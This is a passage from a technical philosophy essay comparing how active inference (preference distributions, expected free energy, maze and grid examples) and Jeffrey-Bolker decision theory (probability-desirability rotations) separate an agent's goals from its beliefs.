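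However, Mateusz Bagiński notes that if rigidity makes a prediction a goal, addictions and biases are goals too. For addictions, this may be acceptable. A smoker who is trying to quit has a rigid prediction that he will smoke after breakfast and a weaker one that he will be a non-smoker by spring. Calling smoking his main goal sounds wrong, but he does go out and buy cigarettes. A Humean who measures the strength of desires by what they make people do has to say something similar about him.

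Biases are much harder to accept as goals. A man may go on believing that flying is more dangerous than driving, whatever figures he sees. His prediction of crashes is as rigid as anyone's prediction of a full stomach, but he doesn't try to cause them. Requiring that a goal also concern something the agent can influence is still not enough to exclude biases. A man who is convinced that his colleagues dislike him could easily make them do so, but he would be horrified at the idea.

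The defender can instead say that a goal is a prediction that the agent acts to make true. *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, an online dialogue in which Bagiński takes part, contains a version of this view. In this version, beliefs and values are the same type of thing, and a state is more like one or the other depending on its direction of fit when the agent deals with the world. Every change in belief is therefore also a change in values, though it may be too small to affect what the agent does. The view is consistent, and it excludes the case of the man who is afraid of flying. But it defines a goal by what the state does rather than by its rigidity, and Humeans have long distinguished desires from beliefs in the same way.

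Some states are still difficult to classify. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo adds that people protect their self-images by avoiding evidence against them, as well as by choosing plans that fit. The same rigid self-image then works as both a goal and a bias. Such cases help explain why *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* says that one can hardly disentangle beliefs from motivations in a predictive mind. The two can still be distinguished here. Someone who thinks of herself as generous can protect that prediction by giving money away or by avoiding finding out how little she gives, but only giving money away makes it true.

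## Preferred outcomes as a separate distribution inside active inference

Clark's account of desire needed a longer-term prediction that stays the same when the forecasts are bad. One branch of active inference includes something similar. Junker and colleagues trace this branch to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and several colleagues. The agent keeps its preferred outcomes in a separate probability distribution, whereas in the older branch optimistic priors drive action. The agent then predicts what each available plan would lead to and favors the plans whose predicted outcomes come closest to the preferred ones.

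### Three matrices and a score

The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it infers it from its observations. Its model of the world has two parts. Matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and matrix B holds the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. A third matrix, C, holds the preferred outcomes as a goal distribution, usually over observations.

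*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can enter either arm, where it must stay, or first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. In matrix B, both arms lead to the same hidden state, while the cue leads to one of two others with equal probability. In matrix A, the arm state produces cheese or a shock with equal probability, while one cue state always produces the signal "left" and the other always produces "right". For matrix C, suppose the agent's preferences are 0.70 for cheese, 0.12 for each signal and 0.06 for a shock.

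The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G:

G(plan) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence of the plan's predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations in the states the plan leads to, so it is high when the agent expects noisy observations. Lower scores are better. For the right arm, the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.70) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.06), or 0.892. For the cue, the risk is ln(0.5/0.12), or 1.427.

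| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the right arm | 0.892 | 0.693 | 1.585 |
| Visit the cue | 1.427 | 0 | 1.427 |

If risk were the only consideration, the agent would enter an arm without knowing whether it held the cheese, but adding ambiguity makes the cue the better choice. The agent then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), which is 37% for the cue and 31.5% for each arm. Once it has seen the signal, it can go straight to the cheese, and that plan scores only ln(1/0.70), or 0.357.

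We can also write the same score in another way:

G(plan) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from its observations. The two terms are 1.585 and 0 for the arm, and 2.120 and 0.693 for the cue. If we treat log preferences as utilities, the agent maximizes expected utility plus a bonus for information. The bonus matters here because Wilson and colleagues let the agent look only one step ahead, so it can't count the cheese it will find after visiting the cue. An ordinary expected utility maximizer that looked two steps ahead would also visit the cue, but only as a means of getting cheese.

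Ambiguity also partly corrects the strange preferences of the café customer, who preferred a coin flip between coffee and tea to a certain coffee because she was trying to match her goal distribution. With ambiguity included, she values randomness only when she can learn from it. The flip had a risk of 0.21 and the coffee 0.41. If the flip is pure noise, it also has an ambiguity of 0.69, so she orders the coffee. But if the result depends on a hidden fact that the drink would reveal, such as what is left in the machine, the ambiguity is zero and she still chooses the flip.

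### Expecting blue and wanting red

Junker and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind is Humean, whatever its designers call its parts. They imagine one that prefers seeing red to blue. It explores its surroundings and correctly concludes that everything around it is blue. This learning changes matrix A but not matrix C, and the agent still prefers red.

Suppose C gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1, but every plan is now certain to lead to blue. Every plan then has a risk of ln(1/0.1), about 2.30, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another. If a door to a red corridor opened, going through it would have a risk of only 0.11, and the agent would go. An agent with optimistic priors would have to keep predicting red in a blue world, or revise the prediction and lose its reason to look for red.

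The argument relies on the agent using C as a benchmark for choosing plans and not revising C when it revises its beliefs about its surroundings. Standard versions of the theory contain equations for updating A and B after each observation, but few contain any for C. Junker and colleagues add that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution over states. Calling C a belief therefore doesn't show that it should change to match the world, since its direction of fit depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

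They also think this version handles conflicting motives better. A dieter who acted on optimistic priors would have to stubbornly predict that she won't eat the cake in front of her. With separate preferences, she can recognize that eating the cake would satisfy some of them and still choose the plan that fits her diet.

This is a good argument about attitude, but it does not weaken the claim about format. C is a probability distribution, and in the maze it covers the same observations as A. The agent's goals and beliefs therefore share both format and content, but differ in what makes them change.

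### Preference as a belief about what one will do

Friston and his co-authors described their 2015 model in nearly the opposite way, defining preferred outcomes as "outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior" (quoted by Junker and colleagues). In their 2022 textbook, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston likewise say that an agent's preference for one plan over another is "simply a belief about what it expects to do" and what it will experience. They say that such an agent has an implicit "optimism bias". A review that shares the textbook's title, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, questions whether this account could apply to bacteria, which approach nutrients but hardly seem able to represent how likely events are.

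Part of the model does fit the textbook's description. Before the agent in the maze moves, it assigns probabilities to its own plans, including 37% to visiting the cue. These are beliefs about what it will do, and they are accurate if it picks its plan at random according to those probabilities. It has these beliefs because of what it prefers, so in this theory a preference for a course of action can be a belief.

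C is not a belief about what the agent will encounter. The blue agent is certain that it will see blue, while C gives blue a probability of only 0.1. If C were also a belief about what it will see, the agent would be contradicting itself, and it isn't. Its beliefs about plans can't replace C either, because it needs C to calculate them.

In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) grant that the mathematics has no term labeled "desire", but in models of decisions they find terms that encode what an agent desires and how strongly. Models of motor control, in which a predicted posture sets off the reflexes that produce it, need no desires, and everyday psychology doesn't posit any at that level either. Smith and colleagues simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and argue that the theory improves on everyday descriptions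 by separating the drive for information from the drive for reward. For example, "it wanted to go to the cue" in the maze could mean that the agent liked the signal or that it wanted to know where the cheese was, and the score has a separate term for each.

Junker and colleagues agree with much of this, but they don't think matching everyday talk is enough. They ask whether C has the role that theories of action give to desire. Part of that role is to change, for reasons specific to desire, when someone learns what she likes.

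Some of the theory's developers now accept the Humean description. Wilson and colleagues, who include Friston, write that active inference "explicitly preserves this classical structure" of beliefs and desires, and cite Junker and colleagues when discussing the debate. But Krupnik (2025) argues in *Born to act* that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary. He defines desire as an inference that begins with the agent's general emotional state and ends with the precision of particular plans. This might explain why a person pursues the same goal eagerly one day and listlessly another. In models like the maze, however, the precision of plans determines only how firmly the agent favors the plan with the best score, and C is still needed to determine which plan that is.

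A broader argument against desires starts from the free energy principle, Friston's thesis that anything that keeps itself in existence will appear to model and predict its surroundings. Some of its supporters conclude that goals, rewards and desires don't really exist. Junker and colleagues reply that the principle may only mean that we can describe every such system as if it minimized free energy. Rocks, oil drops and people could all fit that description through very different mechanisms, and the human mechanism could include desires. They add that the principle concerns variational free energy, which measures how well a model accounts for past and present observations. Expected free energy is a different quantity that scores plans, and one can use it without accepting the principle.

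### Learning what to prefer

An agent whose preferences never changed would be a poor model of a person, so theorists have looked for ways to let the agent learn C. Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed one in 2021, which Junker and colleagues examine in detail. The agent first explores and learns how its surroundings work. It then learns its preferences in much the same way, by counting the outcomes it observes and preferring those it has observed more often. As its preferences become clearer, it explores less and seeks out the outcomes it prefers.

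Under this rule, the blue agent would stop wanting red. Suppose its initial preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 count as nine past observations of red and one of blue. After ninety more observations of blue, the counts are 9 and 91, so the agent would prefer blue with a weight of 0.91 and ignore the open door to the red corridor.

Junker and colleagues describe a similar agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. The agent can't read the menu, so it orders at random and keeps a tally of its orders. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, so it begins to favor spaghetti, which adds to the tally. It ends up eating spaghetti every night, convinced that this is its favorite food. People do grow fond of some things through familiarity, but they can also dislike a dish after one bite or get tired of one they have eaten all week, and nobody has to learn an aversion to pain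 by counting. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can have odd results. In their simulations, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached the goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

Junker and colleagues turn this into a dilemma. If the agent revises C by the same rule and on the same evidence as its beliefs, its preferences and expectations will converge, so it can't want one thing while expecting another. If it revises C by a different rule, or weights the evidence differently, then it treats preferences and beliefs differently, as a Humean would expect. The researchers suggest using C as a placeholder for a value-learning method borrowed from elsewhere, such as reinforcement learning.

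The dilemma is convincing as long as the evidence is about which outcomes occur. A defender could say that enjoyment is also an observation, so the agent could learn by ordinary inference that spaghetti tastes good and squid doesn't. This would lead the agent to prefer spaghetti only if it already preferred enjoyable meals. That preference would then be the part of C that the agent doesn't learn from how often outcomes occur.

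### Value in the prior

Active inference builds the goal into the agent's model of the world, while control as inference keeps it separate. The version of active inference that Millidge and colleagues analyze changes the prior probabilities of observations so that the model predicts rewarding ones more often than they occur.

Millidge and colleagues say that active inference loses a degree of freedom as a result. In the maze, a model with only one probability for cheese can use it to represent how often the agent will find cheese or how much the agent wants cheese, but not both. To isolate the difference, they build a variant of active inference that puts the value in the probability of an observation given a state, as control as inference does with its success variable. In a fully visible world, the variant has the same objective as control as inference. But because its observations are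 used entirely to represent value, the agent can no longer learn anything about a hidden state from them.

Active inference loses that freedom but gains the bonus for information. An agent using control as inference explores only by making its choices more random, so it might find the cue in the maze by chance, while an active inference agent goes there on purpose. Millidge and colleagues connect control as inference with the view that perception aims at an accurate model, which a separate process then uses for planning. They connect active inference with the view that perception is useful partly because it is biased towards what the agent needs.

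This seems to conflict with Junker and colleagues' account, in which the agent's beliefs in A and B are accurate and its preferences are elsewhere. The conflict mostly disappears if we distinguish the derivation of expected free energy from the agent that uses it. The derivation combines preferences and predictions in one biased model. But an agent that stores its preferences separately in C loses no information about its world and can still forecast with A and B alone, as the blue agent does when it expects blue.

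Using the same symbol for preferences and predictions has made the difference between them harder to see. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) note that the literature uses P(o) both for the agent's preferences over observations and for the probability of those observations under its model. These generally can't be the same distribution, because the preferences usually stay constant while the agent acts, but the predictions change as it gathers evidence. The paper therefore treats the preferences as a "target distribution" that isn't part of the model of the world.

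In a revised version of the paper, Champion and colleagues prove what happens if one ignores the difference. Let P be the agent's beliefs and P* its preferences, and assume that each state produces observations in the same way under both. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(state given observation) = P(observation given state) × P(state) / P(observation)

P*(state given observation) = P(observation given state) × P*(state) / P*(observation)

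If we also assume that the left-hand sides are equal, the agent would infer the same state from an observation under either distribution. The factor P(observation given state) then cancels, which leaves P(state) proportional to P*(state). Since both add up to 1, they must be equal. Such an agent prefers exactly the states it already expected, so the blue agent could not exist. Champion and colleagues find this pair of assumptions only in older work, such as a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston, and say that the 2022 textbook avoids it. The proof is strong evidence against treating preferences as ordinary beliefs, because one extra plausible-looking assumption is enough to erase the difference between what an agent wants and what it expects.

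### Preferences that the sensors rule out

The assumption that states produce observations in the same way under both distributions causes trouble even without the other one. In an example that Champion and colleagues give, there are two states and two observations. We can picture them as a red room and a blue room, and a color sensor that is right 60% of the time in each. Suppose the agent's preferences over readings are 0.8 for "red" and 0.2 for "blue". If x is the preferred probability of being in the red room, then

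0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

The solution is x = 2, which leaves −1 for the blue room, so neither value is a probability. Even an agent that was always in the red room would get a "red" reading only 60% of the time. Preferences over readings are therefore compatible with this sensor only if they give "red" a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. With a perfect sensor, any preferences would be compatible.

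Champion and colleagues say this result matters only when a modeler wants preferences over states and over observations in the same framework, or wants to move between the versions of expected free energy that use them. An agent with only one kind of preference can still plan properly.

Utilities don't have this problem. If a "red" reading has a utility of 1 and a "blue" reading 0, the red room is worth 0.6 and the blue room 0.4, and no sensor could make these values impossible. A goal distribution over readings has the problem because it must also describe how often the readings would occur in some possible arrangement of the world. We would expect this of a forecast, but it has little to do with how much an agent wants a reading.

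The choice between states and observations can also affect what the agent does. Suppose it prefers the red room with a weight of 0.9 and the blue room with 0.1. With the same sensor, this implies preferences of 0.58 and 0.42 over readings. The two ways of measuring risk then give very different results:

| Plan | Risk over states | Risk over observations |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red room | 0.105 | 0.001 |
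| Go to the blue room | 2.303 | 0.065 |

Ambiguity is the same in both rooms, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the agent chooses plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), it goes to the red room 90% of the time when it measures risk over states. When it measures risk over observations, it goes there only 52% of the time, because the noisy sensor makes the rooms look almost equally good.

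Neither version is clearly the right one. Champion and colleagues find that the version using states has a mathematical justification, which assumes that the agent's future states will follow its preferences, but it doesn't yield the formula with information gain. The version using observations does yield that formula, but no one has derived that version from first principles. Champion and colleagues add that preferences over observations may be the only option in practice, because an agent that is still learning what the hidden states are can't yet have preferences over them.

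### Four goal distributions in a grid

Someone still has to choose the numbers in C. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tested how much this choice matters. The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see which square they were in (they knew A) but had to learn what their actions did (B). Each agent compared 256 four-move plans, only six of which led to the goal (two moves down and two to the right, in any order).

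Torresan and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, ten of each, for 200 episodes of five steps. The agents' goal distributions differed in two ways. A "hard" goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a "soft" goal spread it out, with more for squares closer to the target. The distribution also either stayed the same at every step or changed with each step to set a route of intermediate goals.

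| Goals | Results |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after the main learning phase |
| Soft, final goal only | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes; at the goal 15% of the time |
| Hard, final goal only | A smaller drop and a similar recovery; at the goal 14.2% of the time |

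The last two percentages are better than they look, because an agent needs four of the five steps to reach the goal and so can be there at most 20% of the time.

The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned least about the grid, because they settled on one route and rarely found out what other actions would do. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that knowing more routes would help these agents if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the intermediate goals came from someone who had already solved the maze.

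The agents without intermediate goals often gave failing plans better scores than successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to how uncertainty about a plan's outcome affects its risk. Suppose a hard goal puts 0.92 on the target and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. A successful plan that the agent knows well spends three steps on squares it knows are not the target and one step on the target, so its total risk is 3 × ln(1/0.01) + ln(1/0.92), or 13.9. A plan so unfamiliar that the agent considers all nine squares equally likely after each move has a risk of only 1.9 per step, or 7.6 in total. A vague prediction overlaps a little with the goal at every step, so its KL divergence from the goal is lower than that of a precise prediction of a square other than the target.

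If each step had an intermediate goal of the same kind, the successful plan would match all four goals and have a risk of only 0.33. The unfamiliar plan would still have a risk of 7.6, so the problem would disappear.

The error comes from the entropy that KL divergence rewards, which also made the café customer want a coin flip, rather than from the goals themselves. If the agent maximized expected log preference instead, the successful plan would score −13.9 and the unfamiliar one −16.4, and it would choose correctly. Rewarding entropy has a useful side effect here, because it leads agents to try unfamiliar plans and find out that they fail. The bad scores also rarely affected the agents much, because they didn't just follow the most probable plan. At each step, they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each action and took the action with the highest total, and the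 six good plans usually outweighed the bad ones.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution is effectively the same as designing a reward function. A hard goal corresponds to a reward that arrives only at the end, a soft goal to one that increases as the agent gets closer, and intermediate goals to the extra rewards that programmers add to guide learning. Minimizing free energy gives an agent no goal until someone, or some process outside the theory, specifies the preference distribution C, even though active inference is often presented as doing without rewards.

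## Probability and desirability as two measures on the same events

Active inference needs a preference distribution alongside its predictions. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory also has two functions, a probability and a desirability, but it attaches both to the same propositions. Jeffrey published the theory in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for it. Lewis used it to argue that desires can't be beliefs about what is good. Unlike most decision theories, Jeffrey's theory allows part of an agent's preferences to move from the desirabilities into the probabilities without changing any of her choices.

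### Averaging over the ways a proposition could be true

Let P be probability and V be desirability. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true, Jeffrey's formula is

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

"I drink from the tap" could come true with clean or contaminated water. The formula gives it a value of 0.9, the same as the thirsty woman's expected utility before she saw the notice.

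Unlike the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, Leonard Savage's theory gives each outcome a utility that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Bolker assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific possibilities in this way, so every desirability depends on the agent's beliefs.

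Acts are propositions too, and choosing an act means making one of them true. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, gives an example about someone who would rather die than live in dishonor:

| | Dishonored | Not dishonored |
|---|---|---|
| Dead tomorrow | probability 0.33, desirability 0 | probability 0.33, desirability 1 |
| Alive tomorrow | probability 0.01, desirability −100 | probability 0.33, desirability 10 |

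Being dead has a desirability of 0.5 and being dishonored −2.9, so he prefers death to dishonor. But being alive has a desirability of 6.8 and not being dishonored only 5.5, so he also prefers keeping his life to keeping his honor. These preferences are consistent because he is almost certain that he won't live on in dishonor, so the −100 for that outcome gets little weight in the desirability of being alive.

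Jeffrey also sets the desirability of a tautology, a proposition that is true however things turn out, to zero. As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, good news then has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. If the woman is equally likely to drink (desirability 0.9) or to stay thirsty (desirability 0.75), "I drink or I don't" has a desirability of 0.825 on her old scale. Subtracting 0.825 from each desirability leaves 0.075 for drinking and −0.075 for staying thirsty.

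### Events as arrows

Multiplying an event's probability by its desirability gives a third quantity:

Q(E) = P(E) × V(E)

If we multiply both sides of Jeffrey's formula by P(A) + P(B), it becomes

Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B)

Probabilities of exclusive events add in the same way, so we can draw each event as an arrow from the origin of a graph, P units across and Q units up. To combine two exclusive events, we lay their arrows end to end. The slope of an arrow is Q/P, the event's desirability, so the agent prefers events with steeper arrows.

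Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agency, illustrates this with a traveler who can take a left path or a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village and the left path to a swamp. The traveler considers all four combinations equally likely:

| | P | Q | V |
|---|---|---|---|
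| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

The last two rows are sums of the rows above them, except for V, which is Q/P. The traveler goes left.

### Turning the arrows

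Jeffrey and Bolker found that other pairs of functions represent the same preferences. Vladimir Nesov restated the point in 2009 in *Bayesian Utility*, Scott Garrabrant put it in terms of arrows, and Demski wrote it up as the "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation". If we turn every arrow counterclockwise by an angle θ, the new values are

P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ

Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ

The traveler prefers E to F when Q(E)/P(E) is greater than Q(F)/P(F). For positive probabilities, this means Q(E)P(F) − Q(F)P(E) is greater than zero. That difference is the area of the parallelogram formed by the two arrows, with a positive sign when E's arrow is steeper and a negative sign when F's is. Turning both arrows by the same angle changes neither the area nor the sign, so the ranking stays the same as long as the new probabilities are positive.

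A turn of 30 degrees gives

| | P′ | Q′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.092 | 0.342 | 3.73 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.279 | 0.017 | 0.06 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.342 | −0.092 | −0.27 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.154 | 0.233 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.371 | 0.358 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.496 | 0.142 | 0.29 |

The new probabilities add up to 0.87. Dividing both P′ and Q′ by 0.87 would fix this without affecting their ratio.

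The traveler still goes left, but for odd reasons. Given that the traveler goes left, the probability of Right World, where the left path is worse, is now 75% (0.279/0.371). The higher stakes in Left World make up for this. The gap between the paths there has doubled from 2 to 4, while in Right World it has grown only from 1 to 1.45. (Demski's write-up gives this last gap as 0.9, which is an error.) The desirability of going left is 0.97, the average of a 25% chance of 3.73 and a 75% chance of 0.06.

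A simpler formula makes the trade easier to follow. If a tautology has a desirability of zero before and after the change, Broome shows that every permitted change has the form

P′ = P × (1 + cV)

V′ = aV / (1 + cV)

where a is positive. The constant a only sets the unit of desirability, so the real freedom lies in c. The 30-degree turn corresponds to a c of about −0.58, which makes good events less probable and stretches their desirability to compensate. A positive c makes good events more probable and shrinks their desirability.

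Ann values every dollar equally and thinks a coin is fair, so she is indifferent between $1.50 and a coin flip that pays $3 on heads and nothing on tails. Bea's utility for m dollars is m/(1 + m), so $1.50 has a utility of 0.6 for her and $3 has a utility of 0.75. She thinks the coin will land heads with probability 0.8, so the flip has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and she is indifferent too. She is more optimistic than Ann about the coin but more cautious with money, and the two differences cancel out.

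They cancel out at every prize only if Bea's optimism grows with the prize. If heads paid $8, her credence in heads would need to be 0.9. Savage's theory excludes her because it requires the coin's probability to stay the same whatever the bet. But traders routinely do something similar when they price derivatives. They treat investors as if they didn't mind risk, and shift the probabilities towards losses to compensate.

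### Limits on the trade

A probability can't be negative, which limits how far the arrows can turn. In the two-path example, a turn of 45 degrees would give the golden city a probability of zero, and a turn of 60 degrees would make it negative. In the simpler formula, 1 + cV must be positive for every event.

Larger stakes narrow the range of probabilities and utilities that fit the same preferences. Bea's utility function is undefined at a loss of one dollar, where 1 + m is zero. If she could lose $1,000, she would need a utility function like m/(1 + cm) with c below 0.001, and her credence in heads on the $3 flip would have to be under 50.1%. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be zero, and Broome notes that this fixes the probabilities.

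Q takes negative values here only because of where Jeffrey put the zero of desirability, so the ban on negative probabilities does not reveal the real difference between P and Q. Nesov instead shifts and rescales utilities so that they are all positive and Q adds up to 1, which is possible whenever there is a worst outcome. For the traveler, adding 2 to each desirability and halving the result gives Q values of 0.375, 0.1875, 0.125 and 0.3125, in the order of the table.

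These numbers form a probability distribution. They equal P′ when c = 0.5, so they could serve as the traveler's credences. *Bayesian Utility* completes the swap by using Q as the probability and −P/Q as the utility. The left path has a utility of −0.89 and the right path −1.14, so the traveler still goes left.

Nesov's Q resembles a goal distribution whose base measure is the agent's own credences. This avoids the café customer's problem with two kinds of tea, because splitting tea divides its P and Q in the same proportions and leaves Q/P unchanged. But Q alone doesn't determine what someone wants. The golden city would have a small Q if the traveler thought it very unlikely, however much he longed to go there. His desire appears only in Q/P, so we also need his beliefs to interpret Q as a goal.

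### Learning doesn't undo it

Conditioning on evidence can't expose the strange credences. The traveler whose arrows we turned thinks that going left indicates Right World, and conditioning on his experience can't correct him.

If an agent learns B and values each fully specific possibility as before, the new desirability of E is V(E and B), which equals Q(E and B)/P(E and B). So learning B restricts P and Q in the same way. Turning the arrows and then discarding some gives the same result as discarding those first and then turning the rest.

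Suppose both versions of the traveler learn that they are in Left World. The original compares 1 for the left path with −1 for the right path, and the other compares 3.73 with −0.27, so both go left. If they learn instead that they are in Right World, the original compares −0.5 for the left path with 0.5 for the right path, and the other compares 0.06 with 1.51, so both go right. They agree on what to do after any evidence, but they still disagree about probabilities.

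Conditioning can move the tautology's desirability away from zero, where Jeffrey sets it. If the original traveler learns only that he will go left, the remaining possibilities are still worth 1 and −0.5, but the tautology is now worth 0.25. We can leave it at 0.25, or subtract 0.25 from every desirability to bring it back to zero. Schwarz argues that this is only a choice of scale.

The theory has more trouble with outcomes that the agent has ruled out. When the thirsty woman learns for certain that she will go to bed thirsty, both P and Q for feeling refreshed drop to zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Feeling refreshed then has no place in her ranking, which is different from her being indifferent to it.

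Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, find it "unpalatable" that Jeffrey's theory excludes events with zero probability, which matter in game theory and in decisions that unfold over time. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) presents it as an advantage that agents don't have to rank things they believe are impossible. The omission is mostly harmless for choosing what to do, because nobody can choose what she is certain won't happen. But it is a real gap in an account of desire, because people still wish for things they know they can't have.

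### Fair coins

The natural objection to Bea is that if she knows the coin is fair, her credence in heads should be 0.5 whatever the prize, which requires c to be zero. Nothing comparable constrains Q. Known chances and past frequencies can show that someone's credences are wrong, but not that she shouldn't want money.

The objection succeeds because, although preferences alone may not settle what Bea's probabilities are, they aren't the only evidence. We could ask her how often she thinks fair coins land heads. But her mistake might be hard to notice. If the flip were one of a thousand whose winnings add up, her rule would apply to her total winnings, and her credence in heads on any one flip would be only 50.05%. The rotation visibly changes credences mainly where a single event decides much of what the agent cares about.

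Other decision theories avoid the ambiguity by using more preferences. Broome explains that in these theories the agent ranks gambles that attach any prize to any event, including impossible gambles, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. If the traveler preferred a gamble that gives him a prize in Left World to one that gives him the same prize in Right World, this would reveal that he thought Left World more likely. Jeffrey's theory uses only prospects that the agent thinks could happen, with the probabilities she actually gives them, so she has less to imagine but her preferences reveal less about her.

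Mongin and Baccelli object that the theory therefore fails to separate beliefs from desires. They discuss two remedies. One is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit, which they consider artificial. The other, which James Joyce developed, adds the agent's judgments about which events are more likely than others. One such judgment can be enough, since c must be zero if the traveler judges that Left World and Right World are equally likely given that he goes left.

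Mongin and Baccelli warn that the second remedy abandons the tradition of deriving probabilities from preferences alone. Joyce (1999) accepts this, because he thinks it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of preference. His position is more plausible when the question is whether goals and beliefs are the same kind of thing. If there is more to an agent than its choices, the fact that two representations predict the same choices is no reason to think they describe the same agent.

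### Evidence and causes

A reader of Demski's write-up asked how the traveler's choice could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. Demski agreed that this was peculiar, but replied that it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms and that using Savage's axioms to rule it out is cheating.

The peculiarity matters more in causal decision theory, which ignores what an act indicates about facts it can't influence. Suppose the left path is worth 0.1 in either world, while the right path is worth 1 in Left World and −1 in Right World. If all four combinations of path and world are equally likely, the left path is better, by 0.1 to 0. After a 30-degree turn, Jeffrey's rule still favors it, by 0.72 to 0.58. A causal decision theorist, however, would evaluate both paths using her overall credence in Left World, which is now 35%. The right path would then be worth 1.14 and the left 0.72,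 so she would go right. So only an agent who treats her acts as evidence can always trade probability for desirability without changing her choices.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that one can use Jeffrey's framework with either rule. Broome recommends treating the theory as an account of how good it would be for something to be true, and leaving decisions to a causal theory. On that reading, the rotation still preserves judgments of value, but not necessarily choices.

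### Whether "probability" is just a label

One commenter on *Bayesian Utility* thought Nesov had simply given a new quantity the name "probability". Another pointed out that any increasing function of expected utility preserves its ranking, and asked why mixing P and Q was special.

Cubing every desirability would preserve the ranking, but the cubed numbers generally wouldn't be the averages that Jeffrey's formula requires. Bolker proved that, under his axioms, replacing P and Q with mixtures of the two is the only change that preserves both the ranking and the averaging.

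P also affects which preferences are possible. Nesov considers three exclusive events a, b and c. If they are equally probable and the agent prefers a to b, she must prefer "a or c" to "b or c". Now let a have probability 0.1 and desirability 10, b have 0.5 and 8, and c have 0.4 and 0. She still prefers a to b, but "a or c" has desirability 2 and "b or c" about 4.4, because b is more probable than c and a is less probable than c. No utility function could produce these preferences if the three events were equally probable. Nesov concludes that an agent's prior credences are part of her preferences. A weaker but safer conclusion is that her preferences limit what her credences could be.

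Demski's write-up originally suggested that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that probabilities may measure how much an agent cares about what happens in each possible world. When a commenter later proposed that the arrows convey an intuition and aren't a way to model agents, Demski largely agreed. By then, Demski thought the main point was that an agent can have an expected value for every event without having an underlying utility function. This suits people, who can compare two events fairly easily but can hardly compare complete descriptions of the world. Demski's point is about the form of preferences, and it could be true even if beliefs and desires are entirely distinct.

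### Separate markets for P and Q

Nesov's suggestion to Ngo for a coalition of subagents relies on the symmetry between P and Q. The coalition would run one market for each, and divide an event's price in the Q market by its price in the P market to get the event's expected utility. On Nesov's scale, the traveler's left path would have a price of 0.5625 in the Q market and 0.5 in the P market, so its expected utility would be 1.125. The right path's would be 0.875. Nesov thinks this would be easier than setting up a market in expected utility directly, because both markets would trade the same type of thing.

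The Q market still couldn't be an ordinary prediction market, since the coalition would eventually decide how the bets are resolved. Nesov compares this to logical induction, which uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Mathematical statements can turn out to have proofs, but a coalition could settle on any values.

Demski has a related hope that agents with different beliefs could merge their preferences by averaging their arrows, though Demski had not worked this out in detail. It can go wrong even in a simple case. Suppose two members of a coalition are considering E and F, exactly one of which will happen:

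| | P(E) | V(E) | P(F) | V(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second member | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average of their arrows | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

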